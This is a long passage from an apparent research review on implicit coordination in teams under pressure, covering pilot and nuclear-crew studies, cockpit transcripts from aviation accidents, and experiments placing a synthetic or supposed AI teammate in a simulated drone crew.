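*What we got Here, is a Failure to Coordinate* (Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris, 2023) makes one of the strongest cases for implicit coordination under time pressure. The researchers studied 16 F/A-18 pilots, who had an average of 412 hours on the aircraft. The pilots flew simulated missions in groups of four, called flights, supported by a fighter controller. The researchers selected 29 events in which a flight fired at an enemy and 29 in which an enemy fired at the flight, then counted the radio messages about the situation in the minute before each event.

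After the mission, the pilots watched a reconstruction of what had happened and rated how accurate their own picture of the situation had been, from 1 to 3. Flights with higher average scores had sent fewer messages. According to the fitted curves, flights with the lowest possible score sent about 44 messages in the minute and those with the highest about 26 to 28. The average scores accounted for 16 to 19 per cent of the variation in the number of messages.

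The researchers also divided the messages into those that went up the hierarchy, mostly towards the flight's leaders, and those that went down it. These are the averages for the minute before each type of event:

| | Messages up | Messages down |
|---|---|---|
| Flight fires and hits | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Flight fires and misses | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Enemy fires, all pilots survive | 36.4 | 15.9 |
| Enemy fires, a pilot is lost | 38.4 | 17.9 |

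Mansikka and colleagues conclude that implicit coordination is clearly the most effective form in air combat. However, they counted all radio talk about the situation as explicit coordination, whether or not anyone had asked for it. Serfaty and his colleagues would call it implicit coordination when a wingman warns his leader of a missile without being asked. So the experiment shows that well-informed pilots talk less, but not that they ask less and volunteer more.

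The study also does not show that talking less made an attack succeed, since there is less to report when an attack goes to plan. The researchers regard the extra talk as a symptom of poor awareness, and argue that once pilots have lost track of the situation, they may not have enough time to rebuild their awareness by radio. The pilots also scored their own awareness after learning how each event had ended, so hindsight could have affected the scores. The 58 events drew on the same 16 pilots, so they are not independent tests.

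The comparison under attack is the most relevant to urgent situations. Pilots talked more when the enemy had fired at them than when they were attacking, and under fire, flights that survived sent nearly as many upward messages as flights that lost someone. The difference was large only when flights were attacking and so had more control over events.

### Patterns that distinguish better crews

In a 2009 study, Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller looked at crews who run nuclear power plants. According to Zimmermann, the crews' anticipation ratios (information sent per request) corresponded well with supervisors' ratings of performance, but the study found no relationship between the ratios and how long members had been in the job or in the crew.

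Researchers have also looked for recurring sequences in how crews communicate. In *Linking physiological coordination and behavioral pattern complexity to team adaptation and performance*, Hałgas, Westerink and colleagues (2026) explain how a computer program searches the coded behaviour for sequences that recur in the same order, and at similar intervals, more often than chance would predict. A question followed by an answer is a simple pattern. If that exchange is repeatedly followed by a clarification, another exchange and then a decision, the program finds a more complex pattern with the simple one nested inside it.

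Hałgas and colleagues report that in simulated nuclear emergencies, the better crews used shorter and less complex patterns. This would make sense for crews that have to follow a structured protocol, since they can deal with one step and move on. But Stachowski and colleagues used the anticipation ratio as a measure of performance. If they identified the better crews by that ratio, part of the result may follow from the measure, because crews that ask fewer questions also have fewer chains of questions and answers.

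Grote's study of airline crews provides some independent support. The seven best crews had more succinct and better balanced sequences of coordination than the six worst. By contrast, Hałgas and colleagues cite longer and more complex patterns in the response to the Apollo 13 accident, when the crew and mission control had to work out what to do. Teams may need longer exchanges in emergencies that procedures don't cover than in those they do.

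David and colleagues looked at how often teams change their patterns. They measured the disorder in emergency medical teams' coordination by calculating its entropy within a window that slid along the recording. In Claude Shannon's standard formula, entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of behaviours of type i. If a team shows only one type of behaviour in a window, entropy is 0. If it shows four types equally often, entropy is 2. A peak in entropy marks a point where orderly coordination is giving way to something less predictable.

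The better teams moved between orderly and disorderly phases more often than the weaker teams, and spent more time in the orderly ones. In the disorderly phases they combined standard behaviours with speaking up and monitoring, while the weaker teams showed less initiative. This fits the view that good teams can leave their routine and return to it. It fits less well with the popular idea that teams switch once from explicit to implicit coordination as pressure rises.

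### Familiar colleagues and the problem of cause

Rasmussen, Tolsgaard and colleagues interviewed ten nurses and eight doctors from two intensive care units near Copenhagen for *Social ties influence teamwork when managing clinical emergencies* (2020). The interviewees preferred to coordinate implicitly in most situations and thought explicit communication was less important among people who knew one another. They felt they had to be more explicit with new or inexperienced colleagues, or when the team was losing its sense of direction.

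Staff also saw risks. One doctor said that when people who know each other well leave things unsaid, some of those things may not get done. Staff said that in a crisis they turned to the colleagues they knew and liked best, who were not necessarily the best qualified. Another doctor found closed-loop communication difficult with strangers, who presumably need it most.

These are accounts of how people think they work, and observation only partly supports them. Zimmermann cites a study by Leedom and Simon in which military crews who had stayed together coordinated more implicitly. Manser and co-authors found that senior anaesthetists coordinated more implicitly than residents. But the seniors were supervising, which largely means watching and stepping in when necessary, so their behaviour may have reflected that role as much as their experience. In the nuclear control rooms, length of service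 made no detectable difference.

Observation can show what experienced people do when their work hasn't been simplified for an experiment. For example, firefighters learn from other people's conversations, which researchers would miss in a laboratory where each team had its own quiet voice channel. But observers seldom control who works with whom, how hard the case is or what training people have had, and any of these can affect both communication and performance.

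Hałgas and colleagues coded 19 medical teams second by second in simulated emergencies at two Dutch hospitals. Teams with more complex patterns received much higher ratings from their trainers, and complexity accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in those ratings. When the researchers controlled for hospital, the standardised effect of complexity fell from 0.63 to 0.003. The hospitals differed in their trainers, scenarios and team composition, and the researchers could not tell which of these differences explained the original correlation. A study in only one hospital would have avoided this problem, but it could not have corrected for differences in skill or experience between individual teams.

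A team's performance can also affect how much it talks, which is the reverse of what researchers expect. When a patient gets worse, the team has more to ask about, and when a patient is recovering, it has less need to talk. Comparing the same crew in two phases removes stable differences between crews, but the results can still reflect differences between the phases, including how well the crew did in the earlier one.

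Staff rosters offer a limited way to study the effect of working together, because they change who works with whom for reasons that may have little to do with the next emergency. *Distributed team processes in healthcare services* describes a study by Akşin and co-authors that used records from the London Ambulance Service. Greater "prior partner exposure" improved performance in picking up patients, and the benefit was larger when the workload was high. This exposure may mean having worked with many different partners rather than knowing one partner well. The records covered time at the scene and handover at the hospital, so they cannot show whether crews with more exposure anticipated one another's needs or just worked faster. A stronger study would assign partners randomly within a normal roster and record how they coordinate on calls.

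## What accident records show about talk in emergencies

Cockpit voice recorders capture real emergencies, whereas most of the crews that researchers film know that theirs is simulated. Investigators transcribe what the pilots said, so a reader can see who told whom what and whether anyone had asked for the information. The crews of US Airways Flight 1549 and United Flight 232 coped with failures that their training had not prepared them for. In the other cases here, people missed a vital fact that they could have learned with one question or one glance.

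### US Airways 1549: few words and standard roles

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later the captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), includes the cockpit transcript.

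The pilots had never been paired before this four-day trip, and the accident happened on their seventh flight together. Each had flown more than 15,000 hours, but the first officer had only 37 hours in an A320.

The two men spoke briefly but often in the minute after the captain said "birds". The transcript has 18 entries of talk between them, about 65 words in all. The first officer had been flying. The captain took over by saying "my aircraft", and the first officer confirmed it with "your aircraft". The captain then asked for the checklist for a loss of thrust in both engines. The first officer read out its steps, and the captain answered with single words such as "ignition" and "idle".

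Most of this is explicit coordination. The captain gave an order, the first officer read checklist items that required replies, and both men confirmed who was flying. They could be brief because each knew what the other's words referred to. Fischer, a NASA researcher, describes earlier work on a simulated cockpit, where shared knowledge helped crew members understand each other's cryptic remarks, gestures and glances.

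The recording does not capture the best example of implicit coordination. The captain told investigators that when he called for the checklist, about 17 seconds after the bird strike, the first officer already had it out. The transcript shows only that the captain gave the order and the first officer started reading 22 seconds later, so without the interview he would seem to have simply obeyed the order, not anticipated it.

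Standard roles probably explain more of this than familiarity does. The first officer told investigators that each pilot had a specific role and knew what the other was doing. Once the captain was flying, the checklist became the first officer's job, as it would have with any other captain. The captain said they were able to build a team quickly because of the airline's training in crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and use everyone's skills.

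Their conversation before take-off also suggests that they did not know each other's habits especially well. The first officer asked whether starting the number one engine first was a practice from America West, another airline. After making a phone call while the aircraft was taxiing, the captain asked "what did I miss?" and learned that they were to follow a Northwest aircraft. The two men asked these questions when they had time and no set wording to follow, but stopped asking once an emergency procedure set out what each of them should say. Their six earlier flights together may have helped, though, and we cannot tell from one crew how two complete strangers would have done.

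The NTSB's investigators used the theory of shared mental models to interpret the flight, so neither the flight nor their explanation of it is independent support for the theory. They wrote that crews who share an understanding of their tasks communicate more efficiently, and cited the Gunship experiment, which had not linked similar mental models to volunteering information.

The shared procedure also had a drawback, because Airbus had designed the checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet and the geese struck below 3,000. Neither pilot knew how badly the birds had damaged the engines, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted. The pilots never reached the part about landing on water. Ten seconds after the strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, without waiting for that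 step in the checklist, and said aloud that he was doing so. The crew never got to that step, and the NTSB concluded that starting the unit early improved the outcome by keeping the aircraft's stall protection working.

As the checklist ran out, the pilots began to ask each other questions. The first officer asked whether the captain had all the power he could get, and later whether he wanted more flap. The captain asked, "got any ideas?" and the first officer replied, "actually not." This fits the theory that teams return to explicit talk when events no longer match what they know, though the last minute of the flight also required more decisions, which could also explain the questions.

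The first officer also called out information without being asked, giving the height and then speeds of 170 and 150 knots. The captain believed that he was keeping safely above the minimum speed, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft was at or slightly below it for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 feet. According to the NTSB, the first officer gave the speeds without saying that they were low. The captain said afterwards that his attention had narrowed to the flight path, so the numbers alone were of limited use to him.

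The air traffic controller could not see the cockpit instruments. He offered a runway at LaGuardia, and the captain replied that they might end up in the Hudson. The controller then offered two more runways at LaGuardia, one at Teterboro after the captain asked about that airport, and finally Newark. These were sensible guesses at what a pilot in trouble would need, but the captain could use none of them, and the NTSB listed the many radio messages among the crew's possible distractions. The controller's most useful contribution might have been to ask, "what do you need to land?"

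### United 232: a failure with no procedure

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines. Forty-four minutes later they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

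Cookson (2025), in *CRM in the Cockpit*, analysed a transcript of the last 33 and a half minutes. He counted 478 speaking turns, including radio messages, or about 14 a minute. The true rate was higher, because the transcript leaves out six stretches of dialogue. The captain took 37 per cent of the turns. Another 17 per cent came from an off-duty captain who trained and checked DC-10 pilots and had come from the passenger cabin to help. The first officer took 14 per cent, the controller 13 and the flight engineer 10.

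Like the United crew, the US Airways pilots who landed on the Hudson talked a lot, at least at first. They and their controller took about 18 turns in the first minute after the bird strike, counting consecutive remarks by one speaker as a single turn. That minute may not be typical of their flight, and the two transcripts are not equally complete. Still, the crews differed most clearly in what they talked about. The US Airways pilots were mostly working through a procedure, while the United crew had to find out what their aircraft could still do.

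Predmore (1991), in *Microcoding of communications in accident investigation*, coded the talk of the crews of United 232 and United 811, both of which suffered catastrophic failures. His method, described in the National Academies' *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination*, groups remarks by the task or decision they concern and looks at what happens when several tasks or decisions need attention at once. This method suits United 232 because the crew had to steer, assess the damage, lower the wheels and prepare the cabin, and a remark about one problem could interrupt work on another.

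Much of the talk served to establish facts. The first officer asked how much hydraulic fluid was left, and the engineer said it was down to zero. The first officer asked whether that applied to all the systems, and the captain then checked that he had understood. Losing every hydraulic system was so far outside the crew's expectations that each man had good reason to make sure, even though the second and third questions might look wasteful under the theory of communication overhead.

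The crew and controller also used talk to correct mistakes. The captain first told the controller that the aircraft could turn only left, then said that perhaps it could turn only right. The controller replied that he understood they could make only right turns, and the captain confirmed it. If the controller had silently settled on the first version, he would have planned a route the aircraft could not fly.

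Talking did not always lead to a decision. The captain asked for ideas about lowering the wheels, but the conversation turned to the brakes and ended without an answer. About a minute later he asked again. They settled the matter only when he asked a yes-or-no question, "Should we free fall it?", and the first officer agreed.

The crew relied heavily on explicit coordination, but the talk also caused problems. The engineer held long radio conversations with United's maintenance staff, who could not help and asked more than once for information he had already given them. The captain eventually told him to stop and return to the work in the cockpit. The controller asked three times how many people were on board, and the captain said that he had no time to find out. In the last three minutes, the crew asked the controller three times to repeat the wind speed or the airport's elevation, once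 because, as the captain explained, "we're all three talking at once."

Familiarity does not explain the difference between the two crews. The captain, first officer and engineer of United 232 had flown together six times in the previous 90 days, and the US Airways pilots had shared six flights. The off-duty captain was a newcomer, but he and the captain had an airline, an aircraft type and a great deal of training in common, so he could take over the throttles before they introduced themselves, nearly ten minutes into working together.

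United's crew had much more time. The US Airways pilots could not have discussed the wheels at length even if they had wanted to, so the difference between the flights reflects the time available as well as the novelty of the problem.

### Silence between crews and controllers

The controller at Sioux City could make sense of the United crew's vague and sometimes contradictory messages partly because they were all native English speakers. Cookson contrasts this with American Airlines 965, which flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 151 passengers and the crew of eight. The American pilots had asked for a route that made no sense to the Colombian controller. He later told investigators that he would have questioned them about it if they had spoken Spanish.

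The controller had noticed that the pilots understood the approach differently than he did, but he did not ask about it because a question outside the standard phrases would have been hard to put in English. Theorists expect people to switch to explicit talk when they notice such a difference. A separate analysis that Cookson cites found that the controller's clearances were ambiguous and that the pilots did not clarify them. Each side kept using wording that the other could interpret differently.

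The crew of Avianca 52 and air traffic controllers had a similar gap in understanding over a more ordinary problem, low fuel. In January 1990, the airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York after long delays in landing. The crew had told controllers they were short of fuel but never declared a fuel emergency, and the controllers did not treat the flight as an emergency. The pilots could assume that anyone who heard about their fuel would understand the danger, while the controllers could assume that a crew in real danger would declare an emergency.

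The Avianca crew would get credit for volunteering information in a count of messages, but they failed to convey that the aircraft had to land at once. A colleague in the cockpit could have worked that out from the fuel gauges, but a controller handling many aircraft had only the crew's words. The controller needed either a standard declaration or an answer to a direct question about how many minutes of fuel they had left.

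Both sides knew their own jobs, and each had some idea of the other's. They had no shared view of the situation and no common leader to decide what mattered most. Under those conditions, neither side could tell from silence whether the other had understood.

The collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, which killed more than 500 people, had some of the same features. According to the National Academies, the radio messages were hard to hear, the speakers could not see one another, and the KLM crew who began to take off were tired and short of time. The National Academies recommend acknowledging messages and reading them back, which can catch an error before anyone acts on it. Read-backs take a few seconds and help most when, as at Tenerife, neither party can see what the other is about to do.

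### USS Vincennes: a report that nobody checked

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew, who all served under one captain, had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to Sperry, the officer in charge of air defence told the captain that the aircraft had turned to attack and was descending and gaining speed. He was passing on preliminary reports from his subordinates that he had not confirmed. Sperry quotes Gough's observation that the officer could have seen the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the read-out on the console in front of him.

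The officer's report was wrong, but it concerned exactly what the captain needed to know. If nobody had asked for it, a researcher counting messages would record it as volunteered information. By the usual measures it would then count as good implicit coordination, because those measures don't take into account whether a message is true.

Weaver, Morgan and colleagues (1992), in *A Review of Potential Moderating Factors in the Stress-Performance Relationship*, explain that a commanding officer's assessment of an air threat depends on five people with different jobs, who pass their findings up a hierarchy. This spares the commanding officer from examining everything himself, but an error made low in the hierarchy can seem more credible as it is passed up. The commanding officer hears it from a senior officer and may assume that officer has checked it, while the senior officer may assume his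 subordinates have.

The crew also had a reason to believe the report, because the ship had recently fought Iranian gunboats and an air attack fitted what they already expected. Sperry thinks the stress of that fighting led the air defence officer to overlook other explanations. Nobody can test this on a single event, and a calm officer might also have trusted his subordinates.

According to Weaver and colleagues, the shootdown focused attention on how stress affects decisions in a warship's combat centre. The Navy's TADMUS programme covered displays and decision aids as well as training. As an early step, Weaver and colleagues reviewed about 800 abstracts to look for factors that might change how stress affects performance. They found 82 relevant studies, most about differences between individuals, such as anxiety or a sense of control.

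The programme's simulator experiments tested whether whole teams could learn to anticipate one another. Sperry describes a different kind of failure on the Vincennes. The captain received a timely report, and the correct altitude was already on a display, but the team had no one to compare the two. Training people to volunteer more information would not fix that unless they also learned when to check it.

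### How the cases differ

The table compares the two flights that ended better than expected with the three cases in which a question or a check might have prevented disaster.

| | Novelty of the problem | Standard roles | One team? | Wrong assumption and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Airways 1549 | Partly new; the checklist was for high altitude | Strong, and both pilots kept to them | The pilots, but not the controller | That the engines might restart; 30 to 40 seconds |
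| United 232 | New, with no procedure | Strong, but the crew shared out tasks as needed | The pilots and a newcomer, but not the ground staff | That the aircraft could turn only left; corrected at once |
| American 965 | A routine approach to an airport | Strong | No | That the other side's messages made sense; 159 deaths |
| Avianca 52 | A familiar danger | Strong | No | That the other side grasped the urgency; a fatal crash |
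| USS Vincennes | An ambiguous aircraft, which the team existed to identify | Strong, in a hierarchy | Yes | That the aircraft was descending to attack; everyone on the airliner |

Every case involved trained people with well-defined roles, so having such roles cannot explain why some cases ended better than others. Roles did help the US Airways pilots divide the work in seconds. They helped less when the problem was a mistaken belief, because people can know what their role requires them to do next and still misunderstand the situation.

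On the two flights whose controllers failed to ask, the pilots and controllers worked for separate organisations, and at Cali they also faced a language barrier. The officers of the cruiser Vincennes belonged to one team and had no language barrier, but they still acted on a false report.

The United crew had an advantage because the failure on their aircraft was so obvious. Everyone on board and on the ground knew that their usual assumptions no longer held, so they asked questions. On the Vincennes, nobody in the chain seems to have realised that there was anything to ask about. Theories in which teams return to explicit talk after a surprise depend on somebody noticing the surprise. For a team that relies on anticipation, an ordinary-looking situation that people have misread may therefore be more dangerous than an obvious breakdown.

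The time a check takes also matters. The air defence officer needed a second or two to look at his console, and a controller could have asked the Avianca crew in one sentence how many minutes of fuel they had left. When a mistake can't be reversed, checks this quick are worth making even if the person making them is almost certain of the answer. The US Airways captain faced a harder choice, because talking over every option would have used up the height he needed to reach the river safely.

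### Cases without a comparison group

Investigators do not publish transcripts of the many flights on which a pilot said little and landed normally, or a controller let an odd request pass without harm. Without those transcripts, nobody can work out whether silence makes an accident more likely, or by how much.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a crew's talk. The United 232 crew joked several times while struggling to control the aircraft, and Cookson credits the captain's humour with easing tension and bringing the crew together. A year earlier, the pilots of Delta 1141 had joked and chatted while taxiing, then tried to take off without setting the flaps, and 14 people died. The cases differ because the Delta crew let conversation distract them from a task. But if the United captain had missed a radio call while laughing, investigators might well have criticised the same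 jokes.

Simulators can provide the comparison that accident records lack. The National Academies describe a study in which airline crews flew a Boeing 747 simulator through equipment failures and worsening weather. Foushee and Manos analysed the recordings and found that crews who talked more about operating the aircraft and exchanged more information made fewer errors. This is evidence against the idea that good crews go quiet, though better crews may have had more worth saying. Other studies have found that crews facing the same scenario communicate in very different ways, so the rate at which one crew talked during one accident is a poor guide to what others should do.

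The NTSB also used simulators to test whether US Airways 1549 could have reached an airport. It could have, but only if the pilots had turned back the moment the birds struck. When investigators allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and choosing what to do, an attempt to return to LaGuardia failed. In hindsight, it is easy to overlook how long people need to understand an emergency.

The same caution applies to the controller at Cali, who explained after the crash that the pilots' request had made no sense to him. Investigators rarely interview controllers about puzzling requests from flights that land safely, so nobody knows how often a controller's silence about such a request does no harm.

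## Experiments that put a machine in one seat of the team

In a simulator, researchers can give one of a team's jobs to a computer program and see whether the other members ask more questions. This comes close to rerunning a flight with a different first officer, which nobody can do with a real flight. The researchers control how much information the program has about its teammates' needs, and they can put the same program in every team. If people make fewer requests because they understand one another, a team should make more of them when one member cannot anticipate what the others need.

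In *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield*, Cooke and Myers (2009) also saw an advantage in consistency. Their three-person teams varied enormously in how they coordinated, and a program that sent and requested information in a prescribed way would reduce that variation. They were developing such a program to fly a simulated drone, and it later flew with human teammates in experiments by Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and others. The program predates language models that can hold an ordinary conversation, so its failures don't indicate what machines can do now.

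### Three seats and one drone

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which a navigator, a pilot and a photographer have up to 40 minutes to photograph a series of targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target and its speed and altitude limits. The pilot and photographer then agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others when the picture is good.

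The teams communicated by text chat, which makes asking questions slow. When Cooke and colleagues compared voice with text in 20 teams, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message. That delay alone could encourage people to volunteer information.

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory and skill. The pilot had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it could not follow all the ways people phrase things, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for writing to it. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the program scored 889 for its flying, well above the human average of about 765. With human partners it averaged 608. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, but flying with people was clearly harder for the program than flying with other software.

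### A machine, a novice and an expert as pilot

The main experiment had 30 teams. The pilot was the program in ten of them, an inexperienced participant in another ten, and an experimenter in the other ten. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and supplying information at the right moment. Each team flew five missions. The table gives the averages.

| | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
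|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Rated teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Teams with a machine pilot took longer to get a good photograph than teams with a novice pilot, but the two groups' mission scores did not differ significantly. Over the five missions, teams with the expert improved, teams with the machine got worse, and teams with a novice did not change significantly. The program stopped responding to its teammates in four missions, so the researchers had to estimate the scores for those missions. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is a journal paper on the same comparison, so it does not add independent evidence.

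The researchers tested the teams' awareness of the situation by introducing surprises, such as a new target, and recording whether each team dealt with them. The expert's teams had about four times the odds of success of the novices' teams, and about seven times those of the machine's teams. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review, links poorer awareness in human-machine teams to synthetic agents' inability to anticipate. But the machine's teams and the novices' teams did not differ significantly in this experiment, so a beginner may anticipate little better than a limited program does.

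### Fewer questions without better anticipation

The researchers also counted several kinds of message. These are the average numbers per mission:

| | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
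| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Cooke and colleagues counted about 15 updates for every six questions in the teams with a machine pilot. These counts do not support their conclusion that those teams pulled more information than they pushed. The teams exchanged less information of both kinds, asked fewer questions than either of the other groups, and had to repeat their requests more often.

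Dividing the updates by the average number of questions in the first and last missions gives a rough anticipation ratio of 2.6 for teams with the machine, 1.8 for those with novices and 1.7 for those with the expert. The expert's teams had the lowest ratio, although they did best on every measure of performance. The ratio similarly favoured Sperry's weakest naval teams.

So people did not ask more when their partner could not anticipate. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the program differed from a human pilot in several other ways. Its teammates asked few questions from the first mission onwards, before they had much experience with its answers. The template may have discouraged questions, or people may have expected little from a machine.

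The novices' teams behaved more as the theory predicts. The number of questions they asked fell by almost half between the first mission and the last, as if they were learning what the others needed and when. But their mission scores did not improve significantly.

### Believing that a partner is a machine

Cooke and colleagues tested whether believing that a teammate is a machine is enough to change how people communicate. Every pilot in their experiment was human, but they told the navigator and photographer in ten teams that the pilot was a synthetic agent, and in another ten that the pilot was a person at another location.

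The two groups had almost identical mission scores (256 and 259) and sent similar numbers of messages per mission (109 and 102). People who thought they had a machine pilot made more suggestions (696 in total against 511), and the researchers took this as a sign that these participants wanted more control, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. These participants also rated the pilot more highly as a teammate, and this difference was statistically significant.

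Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, had reported less friendly behavior in preliminary observations, where people ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. The later count does not rule this out, because it counted a one-word message the same as a full sentence.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) reach a stronger conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*. They report that teams who believed the pilot was human planned more and performed better, and that merely believing the pilot was a machine made it harder to anticipate teammates' needs. The group has since reported that the performance gap was in how efficiently teams dealt with each target, which could explain why the mission scores did not show it. The disagreement over planning is harder to explain, since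 the 2016 analysis found no significant effect on planning.

It is also unclear how many people believed what they were told. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers with a supposed machine pilot said they had suspected a human. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have given them the idea. If many of them did have doubts during the missions, the experiment underestimates the effect of belief.

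Belief could therefore explain some of the difference between the machine's teams and the novices' teams, but probably not all of it. The supposed machine in the belief experiment was a person who understood ordinary English and could respond sensibly, whereas the real machine needed a template and sometimes stopped replying.

### How one member can change the others

The expert's teams volunteered the most information, but they also asked the most questions, in both the first and last missions. This was partly because the script had the expert ask teammates for information when it was due, to make sure it reached the right person in time.

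Such questions can teach people to anticipate. Suppose the pilot asks the navigator for the next altitude limit as soon as each photograph is taken. After a few targets, the navigator knows when the pilot will want the limit and can send it before being asked. Cooke's group calls this kind of influence entrainment. It fits their theory of interactive team cognition, since the navigator learns from the exchange itself, without needing to study the pilot's job.

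The experiment does not prove that this happened. The counts appear to cover whole teams, so some of the extra messages would be the expert's own. The expert also flew better than the novices, which would raise a team's score even if nobody else changed. Teams also earned higher teamwork ratings for sending the right information to the right person at the right time, which the script was meant to bring about. A stronger test would be to replace the expert with a novice halfway through and see whether the navigator and photographer kept volunteering information.

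A later experiment tested entrainment as training. It had 30 teams of three, each with a researcher posing as an autonomous teammate. Some teams practised with a member who exchanged information at the right times, some learned how far to trust the machine, and the rest had control training. The teams that practised well-timed exchange later had higher anticipation ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the machine's failures. Training in trust did not improve performance more than control training did, so extra instruction about the machine does not by itself explain the benefit. These results are better evidence that people can pick up good timing from one colleague, although the higher ratios alone would not have shown it.

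### Heavier work and failing equipment

None of these comparisons varied workload separately from practice. The belief experiment came closest, because its last mission had 20 targets instead of 11 or 12. Questions about teammates' status averaged 8.3 in that mission, down from 12.5 in the first, while people volunteered more updates. Practice explains this shift as well as the predicted effect of workload does, because questions had already fallen to 9.2 by the fourth mission, before the number of targets rose. The decline in questions was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

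An experiment with 22 teams made the task harder by introducing failures. A researcher played an "AI" pilot who sometimes repeated a question that a teammate had already answered, misunderstood an instruction, or flew on before the photographer was ready. At other targets, part of the pilot's or photographer's display stopped working. The table shows messages per minute for the eight best teams and the seven weakest, and the ratios calculated from those rates.

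| | No failure | Display failure | "AI" pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best teams: pushed | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Best teams: pulled | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Best teams: pushed per pulled | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Weakest teams: pushed | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Weakest teams: pulled | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Weakest teams: pushed per pulled | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

When the pilot failed, the best teams pushed 73 per cent more information than in normal conditions, but they also pulled twice as much, so they were not replacing questions with offers. The researchers saw signs of this only in missions that combined the most severe display failure with the most severe pilot failure, when pushing peaked and pulling dipped.

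Teams talked more partly because they could overcome these failures only by communicating. They could have done this by either pushing or pulling information, but the best teams did more of both. Rico and colleagues would expect more questions here, since a pilot who misunderstands instructions no longer fits what the team knows about its work. The researchers also ranked the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, so the comparison cannot show that communicating more made a team successful.

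In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied how volunteering information relates to trust in the same kind of drone crew, again with a researcher posing as the AI. In degraded conditions, the two human members volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, while volunteering and trust both declined between the humans and the supposed AI. People under pressure may therefore anticipate one colleague's needs more while neglecting another's, which a team average could hide. If the supposed AI had been making mistakes, the humans might have treated an unreliable human the same way, so the result does not show that they neglected it because they thought it was a machine.

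### Anticipation once language is no longer the obstacle

Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, identify implicit coordination as the main gap in machines' ability to coordinate with people. They argue that a machine would need a working model of what its teammates know, want and are likely to do next. Their example is OpenAI Five, a group of five programs that beat champion players of the video game Dota 2 but did worse when they had human partners. Other researchers, whose work they cite, traced the problem to training with fellow machines, which taught the programs to coordinate in ways that did not carry over to people.

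Today's language models can handle the free-form messages that the synthetic pilot could not, so a new experiment would not need a template. But even an assistant that writes fluently may have no record of what people have seen or said to one another outside the chat, such as the photographer reading the altitude off the display ten seconds ago. It can also produce messages with very little computation, while each one takes up a person's attention.

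A fair trial would give two groups of teams the same assistant with the same information. In one group it would answer only when asked, and in the other it would also volunteer what it predicted people would need. The researchers would vary the workload and measure how often people used what the assistant offered, how many needs it missed, and how long people took to get back to work after each interruption. They should also check whether people began asking one another fewer questions because they assumed the assistant would speak up.

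## What reviews conclude, and why studies disagree

Most experiments on implicit coordination involve fewer than 50 teams, so a few unusual teams can change the result. Comparing many studies can reduce this problem. Zimmermann, Norbert Semmer, Stephan Marsch and Franziska Tschan did this in a systematic review, which is included as an unpublished manuscript in Zimmermann's 2022 thesis. They conclude that the evidence is mixed on whether, how and when teams benefit from coordinating implicitly.

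### Eleven studies in favour and three against

The four researchers searched four databases in November 2018 for original studies in English, and added one study from 2019. To qualify, a study had to observe or ask about people who interacted directly to complete an immediate task, such as starting an anaesthetic. The researchers did not apply this rule strictly, since they included a study of students who wrote a report over eight weeks and one of business partners who filled in a questionnaire about no particular task. They accepted 31 studies in all, published between 1990 and 2019.

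Zimmermann and her co-authors count 17 studies that tested how implicit coordination affects performance, but they cite only 14 different ones. Eleven of the 14 favour implicit coordination and three do not.

The 11 studies are weaker evidence than that majority suggests. At least five relied on questionnaires, and in four of those the performance scores were also self-ratings. People who are happy with their team will probably rate both its coordination and its results highly. The study of nuclear control rooms used the anticipation ratio itself as the measure of performance. The keyhole surgery experiment compared pairs with people working alone, not teams that coordinated more implicitly with teams that did so less.

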